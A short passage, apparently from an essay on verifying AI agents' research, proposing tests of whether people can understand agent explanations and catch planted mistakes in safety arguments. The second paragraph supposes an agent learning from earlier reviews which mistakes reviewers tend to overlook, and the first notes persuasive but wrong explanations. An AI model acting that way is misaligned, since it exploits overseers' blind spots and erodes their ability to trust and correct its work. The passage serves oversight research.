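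Finally, other people should be able to use the agent's explanations. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to become harder if agents optimise only for results. One test would give some researchers the agent's code and others the code plus the agent's explanation, then ask both groups which changes would break the method. The evaluator should score the answers rather than the researchers' confidence, because a persuasive but wrong explanation could raise confidence while making the answers worse.

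For safety arguments, Carlsmith suggests planting mistakes in conceptual work and testing whether people can find them with AI help. If reviewers found 48 of 50 planted mistakes, they could still be missing up to about 14% of mistakes of that kind. They might miss far more of an agent's own mistakes, especially if the agent had learned from earlier reviews which mistakes people tend to overlook. Some of the planted mistakes should therefore come from arguments that earlier reviewers accepted but later evidence refuted.
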